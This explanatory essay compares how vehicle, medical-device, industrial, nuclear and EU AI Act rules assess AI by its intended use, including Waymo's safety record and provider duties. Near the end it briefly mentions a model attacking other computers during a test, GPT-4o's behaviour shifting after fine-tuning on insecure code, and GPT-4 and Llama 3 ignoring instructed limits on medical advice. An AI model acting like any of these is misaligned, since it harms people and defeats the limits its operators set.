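On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for driverless vehicles, in two texts, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, so manufacturers could not yet rely on them in early December 2026.

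The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to prepare a safety case and a plan for monitoring vehicles after sale. The manufacturer must show that the driving system "poses no unreasonable risk". The rules set no numerical target like aviation's one in a billion. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided any single performance figure, and the minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs record that the draft relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case and reports from vehicles in service. This makes it harder to design a car around a known test, but two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about what risk is unreasonable.

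The manufacturer states the driving system's limits as an operational design domain. The UN's draft guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, assigns the domain to a "feature" of the system rather than the whole system, so the same car could have one feature for motorways and another for car parks, each with its own domain. The EU's existing approval rules work in a similar way. A 2026 European Commission amendment defines automated valet parking as a parking feature that operates within such a domain.

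UL 4600, an American industry standard from 2020, helps manufacturers write the safety case for an autonomous vehicle. It lists what the case has to address, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a type of sensor. The manufacturer must deal with each item or explain why it doesn't apply. UL 4600 also asks for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the case still hold in service. If the case claims that the car always stops for school buses, one recording of a car driving past a stopped school bus is enough to reopen the claim.

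ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI inside the vehicle, including development mistakes, hardware faults and inadequate outputs, such as a network's failure to detect pedestrians in dark clothing. Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle under older standards, then derive requirements for the AI from those hazards. A supplier therefore can't use ISO/PAS 8800 to show that a network is safe regardless of the vehicle it is used in.

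A software change may require a new approval. Under a separate UN regulation on software updates, the manufacturer must check whether each update affects something the authority approved. None of these documents has a separate category for general-purpose AI. A language model would presumably count as part of the driving system if it helped to steer, but not if it recommended restaurants to passengers.

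### Waymo's record

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars operate in mapped areas, and passengers cannot take them elsewhere. California requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the operating domain it has declared, a kind of enforcement that Tesla's Autopilot lacked.

Up to June 2025, Waymo's cars had travelled 96 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In an earlier, peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%.

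The comparison group is human drivers of all kinds in the same cities. Waymo's researchers used police-reported crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and weighted the human figures towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, they also adjusted for unreported crashes. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault, which disadvantages the company. But the human group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober driver in a new car.

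These results are probably the best evidence so far that constrained use can work. They are still weak evidence about deaths, because 96 million miles is only about a third of the 275 million death-free miles needed to show with 95% confidence that a car is no more deadly than an average American driver. Waymo also began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, and the earlier comparison doesn't apply there.

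Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. American drivers must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. In October 2025, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district had recorded 19 such violations by late November, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Nobody had reported an injury, so the violations had no effect on the injury figures.

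The cars were inside their operating domain each time. Waymo could not reasonably exclude school buses from it, because a city car has to share the road with them. The domain kept the cars away from conditions Waymo had not prepared for, but it couldn't ensure that they behaved correctly in the remaining ones. The cars also ran the same software, so the whole fleet had the mistake until an update removed it.

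Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. When a power failure put out signals across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a backlog of these requests left cars standing in the road. Stopping is a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street, but it is less safe when dozens of cars stop at once and a fire engine needs to get past.

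### Medical devices and their intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves products rather than models. A product counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA judges that intent from labels, advertising and other evidence as well as the maker's application. Permission covers only the stated indications, such as flagging possible bleeding in CT scans of adults' heads so that a radiologist looks at those scans sooner. The maker would need separate permission for the same network to flag bleeding in infants, or to make the diagnosis itself.

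The FDA had authorised well over 1,000 devices with AI by 2025, and nearly all were narrow. Developers can also build such products on general models. In 2025 the agency cleared software from the company Aidoc that uses a foundation model to flag rib fractures on CT scans. The clearance covers only rib fractures, even if the underlying model could learn to detect many other findings.

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. This rule is awkward for AI because manufacturers retrain models often, and retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks involved. Once the FDA has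 authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

Suppose that a plan lets the maker of the CT software retrain it for new brands of scanner if it still detects at least 92% of bleeds in a test set of 500. With 500 cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish software that finds 92% of bleeds from software that finds 90%. If the plan instead required each version to be no more than two points worse than the previous one, five updates could lower the rate by ten points without any of them failing. A fixed threshold prevents this. The manufacturer also has to replace the test cases from time to time, because otherwise it may gradually tune the software to those 500 scans.

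A change plan suits a supplier who can describe future versions in advance. A hospital that uses a language model over the internet cannot describe them if the model's developer decides when to replace the model and what to change.

### Language models in the clinic

The intended-use rule leaves a gap for general-purpose models. A developer who sells a chatbot as a general assistant has not declared a medical purpose, even if thousands of doctors ask the chatbot about doses. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, without FDA clearance as a medical device. It can look up medical evidence and help clinicians reason about a patient's care.

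A second exemption helps such products. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from device rules. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, must advise professionals rather than patients, and must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions, saying it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

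The exemption relies on the doctor's review, but the experiments on automation bias, including the one with radiologists, give reasons to doubt that this review works. A language model can also list sources for an answer it would have given without them, so reading the sources doesn't always show why the model recommended a drug.

A developer's statement of purpose does not keep a model within the exemption either. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Weissman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the conditions for exempt software and instructed them to comply. Both still readily produced advice that resembled the output of a regulated device, including in emergencies where a clinician would have no time to review the basis for the advice. This is the same problem as with the crew assistant that its manufacturer approved only for finding pages, except that nobody had restricted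 the output of GPT-4 or Llama 3.

An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and mental-health chatbots a year later. By early 2026 the agency had issued no guidance specific to generative devices, so they went through the ordinary routes. If a company claims its chatbot treats depression, the chatbot is a device and the company must supply evidence. The same chatbot may not be a device if the company offers it for conversation, although users with depression might talk to it in the same way.

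### Industrial plant: the role of the AI and how well engineers can assure it

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, for example a switch that stops a press when a guard is open. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on AI in such equipment. It classifies each application in two ways.

The first is by what the AI does. The examples here are illustrative.

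| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that decides when to shut the reactor down |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that checks the health of a pressure sensor |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model that drafts shutdown logic or its tests |
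| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A network that controls the temperature in normal operation |
| D | Outside the safety system and separated from it | A network that schedules deliveries |

The other classification is by how well engineers can assure the technology. Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle, such as a small decision tree that a reviewer can read. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify sufficient methods to add. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot identify such methods. A general-purpose language model that decided when to shut a reactor down would probably be Class III at level A1, and the guidance offers no suitable set of requirements for that combination. At level D, engineers would need evidence that the same model was separated from the safety function, but almost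 no evidence about its behaviour.

Level C is the most instructive, because it applies to the AI that Winther and Fredriksen place in front of an independent shutdown system. They treat erratic behaviour by that AI as a matter of lost production. But each time the AI lets the process drift, it makes a demand on the shutdown system, and that system can fail too. Suppose that it fails on one demand in 10,000. If the old controller made one demand a year, accidents would occur about once in 10,000 years. If the AI makes 100 demands a year, the rate is

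100 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻² per year

or one accident a century. Engineers don't need to understand the AI to prevent this, but they do need to limit how often it calls on the shutdown system, for instance by switching the AI off after its third demand in a year.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, with separate parts for the requirements, advice on applying them, and worked examples. Engineers will still have to judge the classification for each application, because the available evidence depends partly on what the model has to do. A supplier therefore couldn't label a model "Class II" without reference to its application.

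### Nuclear plant

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They advise operators to start with existing safety engineering, and to judge an AI system by the consequences of its failure and by how much it can do without people. They say designers should make sure the plant stays safe when the AI fails. They also want operators to consider how staff will work with the AI, and to manage the system throughout its life, since a model that was adequate at installation may not suit the plant ten years later.

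Under these principles, good general performance is not enough to make a model acceptable. But they are not acceptance criteria. They set no limit on the number of failures, and a regulator still decides case by case.

US practice on changes is more precise. An operator may alter its plant without asking the regulator first unless the change meets one of several conditions, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, or making possible a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed. The second condition is hard to rule out for a neural network, because the operator would have to show that the network can't fail in some new way. This is easier if a simple device limits the network's output.

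The regulator can also review a digital control platform once for use in many plants. Each plant then has to complete a list of further checks for its own installation. Like an aircraft engine's certificate, the platform's approval applies to many uses but is only partial. This works because the platform has fixed functions that engineers can describe.

General-purpose AI is now used in nuclear plants in a role similar to that of the page-finding crew assistant. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff use a generative AI tool to search millions of pages of technical documents. The tool is not connected to the reactor's controls, but a wrong result could still lead a maintenance crew to an outdated procedure, so the plant depends on staff to check that they have the right document.

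### The AI Act: duties that follow the purpose

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is a product that already needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one, for example software for robot-assisted surgery. The second is when it has one of a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The company that places the system on the market, called the provider, must then manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose.

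None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was that technical standards were late; by October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

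The amendment also moved machinery into the group of products governed by sector rules, which already included aircraft and cars. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Medical devices remain directly under the Act, but the Commission may lift individual duties where medical law already gives equal protection.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the conditions of use. The amendment accordingly narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI systems used solely for convenience or efficiency. Under a second clause, however, such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a company could describe a control-room assistant as a convenience while operators rely on it to find the procedure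 for a gas leak. The company's description alone would not exclude the assistant, because the second clause depends on what happens when the system fails.

In May 2026 the European Commission applied similar reasoning to general-purpose systems in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The draft isn't binding, but it gives providers a strong reason to state limits, since nobody could show that one system meets the requirements for every high-risk use at once.

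The draft also differs from American medical law on human review. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that a person's involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk under the draft, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The provider of a high-risk system has to supply human oversight. The European approach seems sounder, given how often people accept wrong suggestions.

### Who becomes responsible for a general model

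Suppose a developer sells a chatbot for office work, and an engineering firm adapts it to tell control-room staff when to cut off a gas supply. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the firm has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so it replaces the developer as provider of the adapted system and takes on all of a provider's duties.

This puts the duty on the company that knows how the system will be used, but that company usually knows least about the model. To address this, the 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider enough access to test the system. Breaches can lead to fines.

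However, the original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious developer has good reason to do so. The engineering firm would then have a provider's responsibilities without the evidence needed to meet them. A separate paragraph of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it, but a developer who doesn't want such customers can decline to sign. Firms may therefore build high-risk systems only on models whose developers are willing to support them, which would arguably be a good outcome.

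It is also hard to decide what counts as a change to a general system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose and risk class of such systems can be difficult to discern. If operators gradually start asking an office assistant about gas leaks, there may be no single day when anyone changed its purpose.

Under the transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling identical units. A provider could therefore avoid the new duties by not improving an old system.

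### Duties that follow the model

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment left them in place. They must document the model and inform companies that build on it. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market, have extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these include evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model against attackers. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

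A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's usual threshold, under which the modification must use at least a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, that is about 10²⁵. The threshold is simple to apply but is a poor measure of how far behaviour has changed. Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its behaviour widely but took only a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

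Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet the duties for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the code's commitments is to decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the arrangements work. It compares this with good practice in other safety-critical industries. These are duties to manage risk, and a company can fulfil them without showing that its model is safe in any particular use.

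The Commission has begun to use this track. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. A regulator that examined only uses of AI would have had no reason to ask. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

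### Whether the two tracks contradict each other

The EU AI Act's duties for models are compatible with the argument that safety belongs to a use, because meeting them does not certify a model for every use. A developer who meets every duty for systemic risk gains no permission for a high-risk use, and the firm with the gas-supply assistant still has to show that the assistant is fit for that purpose. The law firm CMS writes in *General-purpose AI models* that obligations may apply at both levels.

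The model track mostly completes the argument. It covers hazards that exist before anyone states a use, such as a model that attacks other computers during a test, and it requires developers to pass on information that the next company needs. McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division between upstream and downstream work. The law conflicts only with the strongest conceptual version of the argument, that it makes no sense to assess a model at all.

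The two tracks are not yet connected. Model evaluations for systemic risk focus on large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, whereas the gas-supply firm needs to know how often the model confuses two valves. A model below the computing threshold is exempt from the extra duties unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, but it could still cause an explosion. The duty to disclose failure modes was meant to connect the tracks, but a developer can decline it with a one-sentence statement.

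The table compares the fields as their rules stood in December 2026.

| Field | What the regulator or assessor examines | How the applicant states limits | What a change triggers | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | A type of vehicle with its driving system | Operating domain for each feature | A check of whether the update affects the approval | No separate category; assessed as part of the driving system |
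| Medical devices (US) | A product for stated indications | Intended use, including the disease and patients | New clearance, unless an authorised change plan covers it | Outside the rules unless the maker intends a medical use |
| Industrial plant | A safety function and the equipment that performs it | Role of the AI and required failure rate | A new analysis of the effect on safety | Hard to justify in a safety function; easier when separated from it |
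| Nuclear plant | A plant, or a control platform with further checks at each site | Licence conditions and safety analysis | Prior approval if the change raises risk or adds a new kind of failure | Case by case; early use in document search |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Intended purpose across all the provider's materials | New assessment after a substantial modification; a new purpose can create a new provider | Separate duties for the model, in addition to those for its use |
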